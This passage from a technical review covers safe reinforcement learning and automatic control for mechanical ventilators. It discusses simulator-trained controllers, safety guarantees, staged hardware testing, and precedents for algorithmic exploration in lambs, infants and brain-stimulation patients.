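The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using prior policies trained on systems with different dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in every task and performed at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also worked when its only input was small camera images, and when the prior policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

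The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The program made 60 decisions a second and had to handle delays in the controls and position measurements, which makes this the test most like controlling a ventilator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned about twice the prior policy's reward while staying within the cost limit during learning.

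This is the best hardware evidence for any of the methods here, but it comes from only five repetitions. Even if all five met the limit, the long-run failure rate could be as high as about 45%. The practical version also estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and nobody has proved that this meets the theorem's assumptions. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the software that ran on the car than for the theorem.

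To use SOOPER, a ventilator team would have to supply a prior policy that is safe for every lung it might be used on. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how to learn such a policy in simulation and then refine it on a new task, but tests this only in a simple grid world. SOOPER also needs separate episodes with resets, which breaths on a test lung can provide.

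### Choosing between guarantees and a simple protocol

| Method | Guarantee, if its assumptions hold | What a ventilator team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Staged perturbations | None proven; the team calculates the worst case | Measured valve curve and delay, lowest plausible C |
| PI-SRL | None proven | Safe baseline, distance measure, θ and σ |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Average cost, in expectation | Cost and budget |
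| Predictive filter | Certain, at every step | Bounds on the lung, valve and delay; a backup plan |
| Exploration when no command passes | High probability, over the whole run | Bounds on speed and irregularity, very fast sampling |
| SafeOpt and StageOpt | High probability, over all tests | A safe setting, L, a bound on irregularity |
| Variant using only L | Certain, over all tests | A safe setting, L, maximum measurement error |
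| Learned safety probabilities | High probability that each moment meets a chosen chance of safety | A safe setting that allows resets, many repeats |
| SOOPER | High probability that expected cost is within budget in every episode | Safe prior policy, reliable uncertainty estimates |

The best argument for the methods with guarantees is that the simple protocol depends on similar assumptions but leaves them unstated. An engineer who raises a pulse from 0.20 to 0.30 litres per second assumes that nothing changes abruptly in between. SafeOpt requires the engineer to express that assumption as a number, which colleagues can then question. Automatic methods can also handle several parameters at once, whereas increasing them one at a time by hand would be slow and might miss dangerous combinations.

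The best argument for the simple protocol is that its final safeguard, a relief valve, doesn't depend on a model. The valve opens at its rated pressure even if the estimate of the lung's compliance is wrong. Several of the formal guarantees depend on quantities that can be measured only by running the experiments the guarantees are meant to cover, and Fiedler and colleagues found that programmers tend to substitute convenient numbers. Complex software can also fail in more ways, and on PVP1 it would run on the same computer as the controller and the abort rules.

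For a test lung, the simple protocol is the better starting point. A violation there does little harm, and Suo and colleagues obtained enough data this way to train a controller. If the data prove too narrow, a predictive filter is the most promising addition, because its assumptions concern compliance, resistance and delay, which engineers can measure. For tuning two or three features of a pulse, the variant that uses only L is better than ordinary SafeOpt for the same reason. SOOPER makes sense only if the policy must learn on the physical machine, which Suo and colleagues avoided by training in a learned simulator.

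There is more reason to use a safety filter with a living subject, because each violation matters, but the bounds are harder to establish. A patient's compliance can fall below the assumed minimum within minutes, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The team would have to re-estimate compliance throughout the session, return to the baseline if the estimate approached the assumed minimum, and keep independent hardware limits on both pressure and volume.

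## Training a controller on the collected data and testing it

Suo and colleagues trained the simulator on their recordings, trained the controller inside the simulator, and then ran the controller on the physical test lung.

### How the learned simulator works

The simulator is a neural network. In the first version of the study, it predicted the next pressure from the last five pressures and the last three commands. In the last version, the best networks used five or ten of each, depending on the lung. Ten readings cover about 0.3 seconds. To simulate a whole breath, the program treats each predicted pressure as a measurement and uses it to predict the next pressure.

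This history does not exist yet at the start of a breath, so the group trained separate boundary models for the first few steps. The first predicts from one pressure and one command, the second from two of each, and so on until there is enough history to use a general model.

The first version used five boundary models for most lungs and 15 for the lung with R = 20 and C = 50. But when the group later searched for the best design, a single boundary model worked best on every lung. For R = 5 and C = 10, the error was 0.64 cmH2O with one boundary model, 0.68 with three and 0.72 with five. This is probably because each boundary model gets only one training example per breath, while the general model gets one from every later step. Larger networks helped little, as going from three layers to nine reduced the error only from 0.70 to 0.64.

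Suo and colleagues trained six simulators, one for each lung setting with R = 5 or R = 20. The software selects a simulator according to R and C, so no network has to infer the lung setting. However, none of the six represents a lung between two settings or one that gets stiffer during a run.

### How accurate the simulator is

The group measured accuracy by the open-loop distance. They took the exact commands from a recorded run, fed them to the simulator, and compared the pressures:

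open-loop distance = average over runs of the sum over time steps of |simulated pressure − measured pressure|

Dividing by the number of steps gives an average error in cmH2O. This test is harder than predicting one step ahead because the simulator never receives the true pressure again, so its errors build up. If each prediction adds an error of 0.05 cmH2O and 90% of the existing error carries over to the next step, the total error approaches 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 cmH2O.

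| Lung (R, C) | First version (cmH2O) | Last version (cmH2O) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 5, 20 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 5, 50 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 20, 10 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 20, 20 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20, 50 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The last version reports higher simulator errors than the first on five of the six lungs, but the two columns come from different tests. According to the first version's appendix, its errors are for 480 held-out runs from the grid search, in which a PID controller gave every command. (The main text describes a different test set, 10% of the exploration data.) The last version's errors are for a held-out 20% of all the recorded runs, including those with random perturbations. Perturbed breaths vary more and are harder to predict, so the last version's simulator could be better despite its higher errors.

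The last version's errors are the more useful guide, because training moves the controller away from ordinary PID commands. They are slightly optimistic, though, because each is the best result of the design search. An average can also hide a brief large error. For example, an error of 5 cmH2O on three of the 33 steps in an inhalation adds only 0.45 cmH2O to the average.

Suo and colleagues also define a closed-loop distance, in which a controller chooses the commands in response to the simulated pressure. They preferred the open-loop version because it avoids complicated interactions between controller and simulator and can use the random exploration data. But a controller in use interacts with the lung, and a simulator that does well on the open-loop test can still give a wrong picture of how a controller will perform.

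A controller can work well in a simulator with a small open-loop error and still be unusable on the real lung. Suppose the simulator responds one time step, or 30 milliseconds, too early. This causes an open-loop error of only 0.3 cmH2O while the pressure rises at 10 cmH2O per second, and none once the pressure is steady. But suppose a controller tries to remove half of the measured error at every step. If its corrections arrive two steps late, as in the simulator, the pressure swings around the target and each cycle is about half the size of the last. If they arrive three steps late, as on the real lung, each cycle is nearly 40% larger than the last.

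### A PID controller with a small neural correction

The trained controller adds the output of a small neural network to the command of a PID controller. For a controller meant for one lung, the PID part was the one that tracked best in the grid search. The network receives about ten recent errors, but not R or C. It computes the average of the latest error, the latest two, and so on. If the last three errors were 6, 4 and 2, newest first, the first three averages are 6, 5 and 4. These averages let the network respond to both sudden and persistent errors.

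By the published description, this network has fewer than 100 adjustable weights, compared with tens of thousands in the simulator.

The group trained it by differentiating through the simulator, which means calculating how a small change in each weight would change the simulated pressures. The made-up example from earlier shows how this works. Take the model

next pressure = 0.9p + 0.3u + 3

with a present pressure of 20, a target of 30 and the rule u = k × (30 − p). The next pressure is 21 + 3k, so raising k by 0.1 brings it 0.3 cmH2O closer to the target. The pressure after that depends on k twice, because k affects the second command and also the pressure from which the second step starts. At k = 1 the two predicted pressures are 24 and 26.4, and the same increase in k raises the second by about 0.36. The software does this for every weight over the whole breath, then adjusts all the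 weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total error.

A physical lung cannot supply these derivatives, so a program working with one has to estimate the effect of each change by trial. *Deluca* (Gradu, Hallman and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library that includes the learned lung. In one of its tests, on planning the flight of a simulated drone, estimating the derivatives by trial took 16 times as many simulator evaluations to reach essentially the same solution.

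But the derivatives describe the simulator, and the lung may respond differently. The other model in the made-up example, 0.7p + 0.1u + 9, also predicts a pressure of 24 at k = 1, but raising k by 0.1 brings its pressure only 0.1 closer. Unperturbed recordings cannot distinguish the two models, so a simulator trained on them could predict every pressure well and still give derivatives that are wrong by a factor of three.

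### Why the correction has to stay limited

Training searches for the controller with the lowest error in the simulator. Some controllers score well because they track the target accurately, and others because the simulator predicts their effects incorrectly. A more extensive search finds more controllers that score well because of simulator errors.

Suo and colleagues built the controller around PID partly to prevent this, and used a regularisation parameter, λ, to control the correction. They found this much better than using whichever controller did best in the simulator. In a simple version of the idea, the program minimises

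simulated error + λ × average size of the correction

Suppose one controller has a simulated error of 1.2 and makes corrections that average 5 units of valve command. Another has a simulated error of 0.9, but its corrections average 40 units. With λ = 0.02, the totals are 1.3 and 1.7, so the program selects the first. If the simulator is inaccurate for large commands and the second controller's real error is 2.5, the penalty has prevented a bad choice.

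A penalty makes large corrections less likely but does not rule them out. A team could also clip the correction to, say, 20 units in either direction, and then work out the worst case as it would for a perturbation of that size.

The PID part needs the same scrutiny because, as the best tracker, it had a much higher P than the gentle baseline the group had explored around. If the simulator's training data included the grid-search runs, as the last version's wording suggests, it covered the strong PID controllers, but without random perturbations.

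### Comparison with PPO and DQN

The group also trained controllers in the simulator with two popular reinforcement-learning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) tries random variations of its actions, makes the successful ones more likely, and limits how much the policy changes in each update. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action in a fixed list.

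PPO and DQN tracked about as well as the group's method of differentiating through the simulator, which scored slightly better. The group's method trained in about 100 episodes, each a single inhalation, while PPO and DQN took tens of thousands. Finding good settings for those two also took 720 tuning trials for one and 180 for the other.

If each breath lasts 3 seconds, 100 breaths would take five minutes on a physical ventilator, and 30,000 would take 25 hours. Doing 720 runs of 30,000 breaths would take 18,000 hours, which is about two years on one machine or 75 days on the group's rack of ten.

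This leaves out the data needed to build the simulator. Suo and colleagues say their method needs orders of magnitude fewer samples even when those data are counted, but that depends on which recordings one includes. The grid search alone took 7,200 breaths per lung. If the simulator used all of them, the method would need about a quarter as many breaths as one run of 30,000. The reduction becomes very large once tuning is included, because every trial in the simulator reuses the same recordings. The comparison was also entirely in simulation, so it does not show which method would have tracked best on the lung.

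Learning directly on a device can be practical if there is little to learn. *Model Predictive Control with Reference Learning* (Flürenbrock, Büchel and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft robotic actuator that changes the pressure around a model brain. A conventional predictive controller moves the motor within safety limits, and a learning program adjusts only the path the motor should follow. The learning program found a path that gave the desired mean pressure and amplitude in fewer than 20 iterations. Compared with PID, the predictive controller cut the average error in motor position by 83%. A ventilator team could keep a conventional fast controller and learn a small adjustment to its target from breath to breath.

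### Results on the physical test lung

On the real machine, the controllers trained for a single lung tracked the target better than the best PID controller on all six settings. Suo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the average error was 22% lower on the setting with the largest improvement.

They also trained one controller to handle several lungs, and its error was up to 32% lower than that of the single PID controller that did best over the same lungs. According to the first version of the study, this controller was trained on the three lungs with R = 20 and also beat the PID controllers tuned for each lung separately. The extended abstract by Suo and colleagues instead describes training on all six simulators, so it isn't clear how many lungs the 32% figure covers.

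These results are good evidence that the method works. The simulator was accurate enough that a controller trained in it outperformed PID without further training on the hardware. The comparison slightly favoured PID, because the group chose the PID gains from 400 pairs by their scores on the physical lung, and the best of 400 noisy scores usually overstates performance a little.

The results are weaker evidence of how the controller would compare with a commercial ventilator. On a child-sized test lung, LaChance and colleagues found that the PVP1 ventilator, under its own PID controller, strayed slightly further from its targets than a Servo-I, a commercial machine. They thought the control rule was the limitation, since the hardware could deliver air quickly. Commercial controllers may therefore already achieve part of the 22% improvement.

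Several other questions remain open, besides those that no passive test lung can answer:

- **Peak pressure.** The score is an average error, so it can improve while the highest pressure gets worse. In the one example that Suo and colleagues plot, the learned controller rises quickly and holds steady while PID overshoots, but one example can't rule out rare spikes.
- **Unfamiliar lungs.** The multi-lung controller ran on the settings it had trained on. This shows that one controller can serve several known lungs, but not that it can handle a new one. The group also left out R = 50, the most resistant airway.
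- **Rare failures.** If the learned controller had the same short runs as PID, it delivered too few breaths on each lung to reveal rare failures.

It is also unclear how much the random perturbations contributed. The published comparisons are with PID, PPO and DQN, not with the same controller trained on unperturbed recordings. *VentAgent* trains the same control methods on data from different collection strategies, and the ventilator study could use this design to measure the effect of the perturbations. The team would train one simulator on PID recordings and another on an equal number of perturbed breaths, then compare the resulting controllers on the test lung.

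### Later uses of the data and simulators

Later researchers have mostly used the public data to predict pressure, as in *Development of a hybrid LSTM with chimp optimization algorithm* and the study by Diao and Wang. Diao and Wang's abstract also mentions better tracking of pressure waveforms, but they score their model by how closely it predicts the recorded pressures, which is different from tracking a waveform.

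A model that predicts pressure well may not work as a simulator for training a controller. Many leading entries in the Kaggle competition take the commands for the whole breath as input at once, but a controller chooses its later commands only after the earlier pressures are measured.

The public data include 30,126 training breaths at R = 50, about 40% of the total, so a team could use them to build simulators for the three lungs that the controller tests left out. The team would first have to check that the commands in those breaths are informative enough.

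The original software is no longer under active development. Google's *deluca-lung*, a public repository of the lung code, has been read-only since January 2023. No later published study appears to have tested a controller from these simulators on a physical ventilator.

### When the controller leaves the explored range

The main danger in this approach is that the trained controller takes the lung into states the data do not cover. The simulator still makes predictions there, but without support from the data. Testing the simulator on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because those recordings come from the same controllers and perturbations as the training data.

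Suo and colleagues describe the ventilator and lung as too complex to simulate completely, with chaotic behaviour in extreme cases.

A model can mispredict the flow for valve commands that are missing from the recordings. Suppose the recordings contain no commands above 30 late in the breath. According to the rough formula from Google's lung simulator, the flow rises from 0.03 at a command of 20 to 0.17 at 30. A model that continues this in a straight line predicts 0.31 at a command of 40, but the formula gives 0.71, more than twice as much. The resulting pressure might also be outside the recorded data, which would make the model's next prediction even less reliable.

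A controller trained in simulation can also perform best there and worst on hardware. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) describes several controllers for a balancing machine, all of which could balance it. One neural network recovered fastest in the simulator but visibly oscillated on the real machine. Its response to angular velocity was barely within the range of gains that had worked in earlier tests.

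A ventilator team can check for the same problem before using any hardware by increasing the latest error in the controller's input by 1 cmH2O and seeing how much the command changes. If the command rises by 15, the controller is reacting more strongly than any PID controller in the grid search, where P went no higher than 10.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

One check is to measure how far each simulated state lies from the training data. Looking at pressure and command separately is not enough, because the combination may be new. Suppose that in the data, pressure averages 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and the command averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is −0.9, because the controller closes the valve as pressure rises. A distance that takes the correlation into account, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives:

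| Pressure | Command | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.5 |

In both rows, each value is one standard deviation from its average. But the data contain many breaths with high pressure and a nearly closed valve, and almost none with high pressure and a wide-open one. To choose a threshold, the team can calculate the same distance for held-out breaths and use, for example, the 99th percentile. In practice, the check should include all the past pressures and commands that the simulator uses.

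The team can also train several simulators on different random samples of the recorded runs and test the new controller in each. Where the data are plentiful, the simulators should agree. If one predicts a peak pressure of 32 cmH2O and another predicts 41, the team should not trust either. Agreement is less conclusive than disagreement, because all the simulators can share an error that comes from the data, such as sensor drift. Adding a simple physics model helps, since its errors have different causes.

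A third check needs no new experiments, because the team already has recordings of the 400 PID controllers that the grid search ran on each physical lung. The team can leave the recordings of some controllers, particularly the strongest, out of the training data and then run those controllers in the simulator. The ones that overshot or rang on the lung should also do so in the simulator, and the controllers should rank in roughly the same order on both. This tests the closed-loop behaviour that the open-loop distance misses.

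### Returning to the hardware in stages

Passing these checks makes the first hardware run safer but does not make it safe. The team should give the new controller authority gradually:

| Stage | What drives the valve | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | New controller, in several simulators | Pressures stay within limits in all of them, even with one extra step of delay |
| Silent run on the test lung | Baseline only | The new controller's commands rarely leave the explored range |
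| Partial control | Baseline plus a fraction w of the difference | Measured pressures match the predictions for that w |
| Full control | New controller | 300 breaths at each target pressure without an abort |
| Changed lung | New controller, while an operator changes R or C | The baseline takes over correctly when needed |

Under partial control, the device receives a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, where w is the weight on the new controller's command. If the baseline command is 20 and the new command is 50, the device receives 23 when w = 0.1 and 35 when w = 0.5. The team should compare the measured pressures with the simulator's predictions at every value of w, because a mixture of two good controllers can behave badly.

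*Model-in-the-Loop Simulation of Mechanical Ventilation in Neonates* (Pfannschmidt, Voigt and colleagues, 2025) presents a combined model of the patient and ventilator for testing automatic controllers before they reach hardware. The model takes ventilator settings as inputs and produces simulated pressure, flow and exhaled carbon dioxide, so it suits the slow task better than valve control. For both tasks, it is still a good idea to test the controller in a simulator that was not used in training, because the controller has had no chance to exploit that simulator's errors.

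During every hardware stage, the baseline controller should take over if the state is too far from the training data, if the pressure differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, or if the pressure nears the abort limit. It should then keep control until the breath ends, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly and cause pressure swings that neither would cause alone.

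The handover also needs care because a PI controller's output depends on its accumulated error. Suppose the baseline has I = 3 and keeps calculating in the background while the new controller holds the pressure 1 cmH2O below the target for 20 steps. The baseline's accumulated term grows by 3 × 20 = 60, so the valve would jump open when the baseline took over. Engineers usually avoid this by setting the accumulated term so that the baseline's first command equals the last one sent. If the last command was itself dangerous, the software should instead close the inlet valve first, then restart the baseline from a command that normally holds the present pressure.

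The team should use the gentle baseline for this purpose, because the PID controller inside the trained controller has higher gains and may already be contributing to the problem.

Each stage also produces data from breaths in the states that the new controller visits. The team can add small perturbations to these breaths, retrain the simulator on the larger dataset and then retrain the controller. If the retrained controller behaves differently, it has to start again from the simulation stage, because the earlier hardware tests were of the previous version.

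## Collecting data on animals and people

Only tests on living subjects can show how a controller handles breathing effort, gas exchange and changing lungs. In some studies on animals and people, an algorithm explored on the subject, choosing settings to learn from the response. In others, engineers designed or trained a controller beforehand and only tested it on the subject. A successful test of a finished controller is weak evidence that exploration would have been safe, because the controller does not try unusual settings on purpose.

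### Carbon dioxide control in preterm lambs

Doctors use the pressure of carbon dioxide in the arterial blood to judge whether a patient is getting enough ventilation. Too little ventilation raises this pressure and too much lowers it. In premature babies, very high or low pressure and large swings are associated with severe bleeding in the brain. A group centred on RWTH Aachen University in Germany has built a controller to keep the pressure steady and tested it on preterm lambs.

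The controller does the slow task of choosing ventilator settings. *Ventilation of neonates*, by Löwenstein Medical, the ventilator maker that took part in the project, explains how it works. A sensor near the breathing tube measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out, and the software estimates the arterial value from it. It then compares this estimate with a target, calculates how much gas the lamb should breathe per minute, and converts that amount into a peak inspiratory pressure (PIP) and a breathing rate. In *Closed-Loop Control of Arterial CO2 in Mechanical Ventilation of Neonates*, Buglowski, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2022) tried the controller on a mathematical model of a patient before using it on lambs. Engineers had designed its rules in advance, so no algorithm explored on the animals.

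The researchers deliberately pushed lambs out of the normal range. In an early trial, they under-ventilated the animal until a blood sample showed 59 mmHg, then switched on the controller with a target of 45 ± 3 mmHg. The estimate reached the target after 2.5 minutes, and a blood sample after 15 minutes showed 43.2 mmHg, close to the estimate of 44.5. In a second test, the controller kept the estimate in the target range for three hours, and blood samples differed from it by 0.2 to 3.7 mmHg.

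Pfannschmidt, Aydin and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Negative Arterial to End-Tidal CO2 Gradients*, describe the full dataset of 63 lambs and 650 hours on the first day of life, about ten hours per lamb. Either neonatologists or the controller set the ventilator. Some manoeuvres deliberately over-ventilated or under-ventilated the lambs, and the team took a blood sample every 30 minutes. The analysis excludes three lambs for technical problems and two for severe health complications. The paper does not give a cause for the complications, and preterm lambs are fragile, so these two cases do not show whether the manoeuvres caused harm.

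The manoeuvres were meant to test the controller, but they also widened the range of carbon dioxide values in the recordings, so Pfannschmidt and colleagues kept those passages in the data. Grüne, Olivier and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the estimation of PaCO2 from etCO2 during ventilation through non-invasive parameters*, used data from 51 lambs to fit a formula for estimating the arterial value and tested it on 12 others. The average error was 3.8 mmHg, compared with 5.2 mmHg for the uncorrected sensor reading. The method used in the trials, which corrects the reading after each blood sample, had an error of 2.8 mmHg, but it requires frequent samples, and premature babies have little blood to spare.

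These errors matter for safety because the estimate is also the warning signal. With the new formula, 95% of the estimates were between 11.6 mmHg below and 8.2 mmHg above the measured value. When the estimate is 45 mmHg, the true value could therefore be about 57 mmHg, nearly as high as the level the team had produced on purpose. Arterial carbon dioxide was on average 5.7 mmHg higher than the exhaled value, but in 185 of 1,182 samples it was lower, by 4.1 mmHg on average. A controller that always added 5.7 mmHg to the sensor reading would overestimate by about 10 mmHg in those cases and ventilate the lamb too much.

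Most of these lambs made little breathing effort of their own. In the 12 that Grüne and colleagues used for testing, the median share of spontaneous breaths was zero. In *Closed-Loop Control of Arterial CO2 for Neonatal Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), Pfannschmidt, Buglowski and colleagues extended the controller to lambs that breathed for themselves. They judged its behaviour adequate in preliminary experiments and called for further evaluation. In 2025, Pfannschmidt and colleagues wrote that automatic control of carbon dioxide in newborns was still at the research stage, while oxygen control systems were already available.

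### Oxygen control in newborn babies

*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* traces automatic control of ventilation to 1953, when a team used feedback from exhaled carbon dioxide to regulate an iron lung.

*Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a finished controller in 40 ventilated babies. Eighteen had their oxygen adjusted automatically and the others had it adjusted manually, from the first day of ventilation until they came off the ventilator. Automatic control increased the time in the target range of oxygen saturation (92–96%) by 32% and reduced the time above it by 20%.

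The trial compared two ways of controlling oxygen and did not collect data to train a controller, so it is not a precedent for exploration. Keeping oxygen on target also does not guarantee that babies do better. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025) reviewed studies of babies who receive breathing support without a tube in the windpipe. It found better control of oxygen but no reports on clinical outcomes.

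### Searching for brain-stimulation settings on the patient

The clearest examples of algorithms exploring on people come from deep brain stimulation. This treatment sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain and can reduce tremor and other movement problems. Badly chosen settings can cause tingling, muscle contractions or trouble speaking.

Clinicians find each patient's settings by trial and error. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) describes this as taking months, and Louie, Petrucci and colleagues write in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (2021) that it is susceptible to clinician bias. Ordinary care therefore already involves exploration, which an algorithm can take over.

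In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) let an algorithm run this search on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. All had lived with the implant for at least six months and already had settings chosen by a clinician. The researchers switched off the stimulation, waited ten minutes for its effect to fade, and started the search. They used Bayesian optimisation, which SafeOpt builds on, to vary the amplitude and the choice of electrode contacts on one side of the brain. Pulse width and frequency stayed at each patient's usual values.

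At each setting, a smartwatch measured tremor on a scale from 0 to 4 and the patient rated any side effects. The score was the change in tremor plus a penalty for side effects, so lower was better:

| Side effects | Penalty | Score if tremor falls by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| Mild | 1 | −1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 |
| Severe | 5 | 3 |

No stimulation has a score of zero. A moderate side effect cancels any possible improvement, because tremor can fall by at most 4 points.

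In the first phase of the study, a clinician set the maximum amplitude for each group of contacts. In the second phase, the maximum was 5 volts for everyone, and a version of the search with safety constraints learned each patient's limits. The researchers could shut off the stimulation quickly. The search required testing an average of 15.1 settings with the clinician's limits and 17.7 with the learned limits.

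The best automatic settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' usual ones, although the patients and the examiner knew which settings were in use during this comparison. Sarikhani and colleagues conclude that the system is efficient and safe. The study supports this for short, supervised sessions with people who had already tolerated stimulation for months. It is too small to rule out uncommon reactions, because even if none of 15 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

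A similar search has worked on live rats. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, the algorithm changed the stimulation amplitude after each trial of a mental task to find the amplitude that gave the fastest reactions. It settled on non-zero amplitudes in all six rats, comparable to those found by testing settings across the whole range. But a setting that speeds up reactions may still be unpleasant, and rats cannot report this.

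*Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization* (Schrum, Connolly and colleagues, 2020) tests its algorithm in simulation, on Gaussian processes fitted to earlier data from six rats. Those data came from a sweep through the stimulation settings in the live animals, without the safe method, which came later. The abstract refers to finding settings for stimulation in a rat's brain without triggering seizures, so it is easy to mistake the study for a live one.

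### Training a stimulation controller between clinic visits

Bayesian optimisation finds one good setting and keeps it. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead trained controllers that adjust the stimulation amplitude every two seconds. This study of four patients is the closest human counterpart to the ventilator work, because it also collected data with random commands and then trained neural networks on the recordings.

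The early data came from a controller that stimulated patients at random amplitudes between a lower bound and the amplitude their clinician had chosen, so the exploration never went above a level they already received. The lower bound was set for their safety and acceptance, since too little stimulation lets the symptoms return. Ordinary recordings would have been of little use because approved devices stimulate at a fixed amplitude.

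The controller's input was the last 20 seconds of a brain signal that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. The reward at each step was −0.3 times the stimulation amplitude, measured as a fraction of the clinician's setting, with a further −1 if the signal was above a threshold. Full amplitude with a low signal therefore scores −0.3, half amplitude with a low signal scores −0.15, and no stimulation with a high signal scores −1. The best policy uses only as much stimulation as it takes to keep the signal below the threshold.

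Training took place between monthly visits, when the patient was not connected to the system. A learned model of the patient's responses predicted each new controller's results, including tremor and the patient's rating at the end of a session. The team used these predictions to choose controllers for the next visit. It tested two to four per day under close clinical supervision, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes separated by sessions of constant stimulation. The test data went into the next round of training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends such cycles of live use and offline analysis for systems that interact with people.

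The learned controllers used 20–55% less energy than constant stimulation. Most comparisons of tremor, hand speed, brain signal and patient rating showed no statistically significant difference. These results are encouraging, but a few short sessions per patient could easily miss a moderate loss of benefit and cannot show how the controllers perform over a day at home.

The learned controllers ran for about 15 hours in total across the four patients and made roughly 27,000 decisions. A ventilator controller that acts 33 times a second makes that many in 14 minutes. A clinician watching a stimulation session has time to notice a bad choice and stop the next one, but nobody could do that with valve commands sent that fast.

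### Spinal stimulation in one patient

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt, their two-stage search for safe settings, on a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). They wanted to find patterns of spinal stimulation that helped the patient grip. Poor patterns are often painful and could set back rehabilitation.

The study had 564 trials over ten weeks, each with one pattern from a 32-channel electrode. StageOpt chose the patterns, so it explored directly on the patient. The researchers searched the frequency and amplitude exhaustively, but only over a narrow range. They report that StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. If the trials were independent, this would put the rate of unsafe choices below about 1 in 190 for this patient. This is weak evidence about other patients, whose injuries and electrode positions would differ.

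The physicians were confident that the method had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. The data could not fully confirm this clinical judgement, because a method that avoids all patterns it classifies as unsafe provides no data on how many of them would have been harmless.

After about 400 iterations, the patterns it chose scored higher than the physicians' best choice. Part of this improvement may have come from ten weeks of practice at gripping. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and responses stay the same, an assumption that would also be a problem in a ventilated patient.

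### Insulin doses for simulated patients

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, applied a safe search to mealtime insulin doses. They tested it on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the FDA accepts, so the study has no data from people.

Each virtual patient ate the same meal, with 80 grams of carbohydrate, and the algorithm chose the insulin dose. The goal was to keep blood glucose near its target, with the constraint that it must not fall below 70 mg/dL after the meal. The algorithm adds a penalty that grows to infinity as a dose approaches the edge of the region it estimates to be safe, so it always chooses a dose inside that region.

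The algorithm gets one result per meal. The paper shows what the algorithm had learned about one virtual patient after 15 meals, which would take a real person five days at three meals a day. Results from a trial on people would also be much noisier than those from a simulation with identical meals, because real meals vary and exercise or illness can change the effect of a dose.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle suggest an insulin dose of zero as a safe starting point. Zero is safe against low glucose, the only danger their constraint covers. But a person with type 1 diabetes who takes no insulin with a meal can have high glucose for hours. Before using such a method on people, a team would need limits on both low and high glucose.

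### What makes exploration tolerable

Devices differ greatly in how much time they leave to react to a bad choice. The table below also includes powered knee prostheses and the anaesthetic propofol because they are opposite extremes in how well the subject can object.

| What the algorithm varies | How soon harm can appear | What limits it | Can the subject object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or spinal stimulation | Seconds to minutes | Switching off | Yes |
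| Resistance of a powered knee | Within one step | A harness that prevents a fall | Yes |
| Ventilator rate and PIP | Minutes for carbon dioxide | Restoring the old settings | Not if sedated |
| Propofol dose | Minutes | Stopping the drug and supporting breathing | Not once unconscious |
| Mealtime insulin | Hours | Sugar, since nobody can remove the insulin | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Ventilator valve commands | Fractions of a second | Opening the outlet valve | Not if sedated |

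Preventing an injury depends on responding in less time than passes between the first warning and the injury, so slow harm is not always easier to prevent than fast harm. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it reaches 70 in 15 minutes, which is about how long sugar takes to work, so someone who waits for the reading of 100 may already be too late. Air flowing at 1 litre per second into a very stiff lung (C = 10 mL/cmH2O) raises its pressure from 23 to 30 cmH2O in 0.07 seconds, but a fast abort rule can close the valve in 0.04 seconds.

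A response also has to undo the harm, not just end its cause. Switching off a stimulator usually ends the tingling, but opening a ventilator's outlet valve does not repair torn lung tissue, even though it lowers the pressure at once. An abort rule also does not prevent injury that builds up over many breaths.

Patients' reports help detect discomfort, which no sensor measures directly. Sarikhani and colleagues included these reports in the score, so the search learned to avoid settings that patients disliked. But a report can warn of something severe only if the subject feels something mild first, which is more likely if the amplitude increases gradually than if the search jumps from a low to a high amplitude. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares some of these searches to trying on glasses, where the patient says whether each setting is better than the last, and notes that the answers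 can be hard to reproduce because patients' needs change. Gazi and colleagues add that exploration can burden people or lead them to drop out, even if it does not injure them.

Exploration is also safer if the subject can manage without the device. Lohse mentions a system by Keogh and colleagues that stimulated the nerve to the diaphragm and automatically searched for the most effective settings. The subjects were healthy volunteers, who could breathe for themselves if a setting did not work, unlike a sedated patient on a ventilator.

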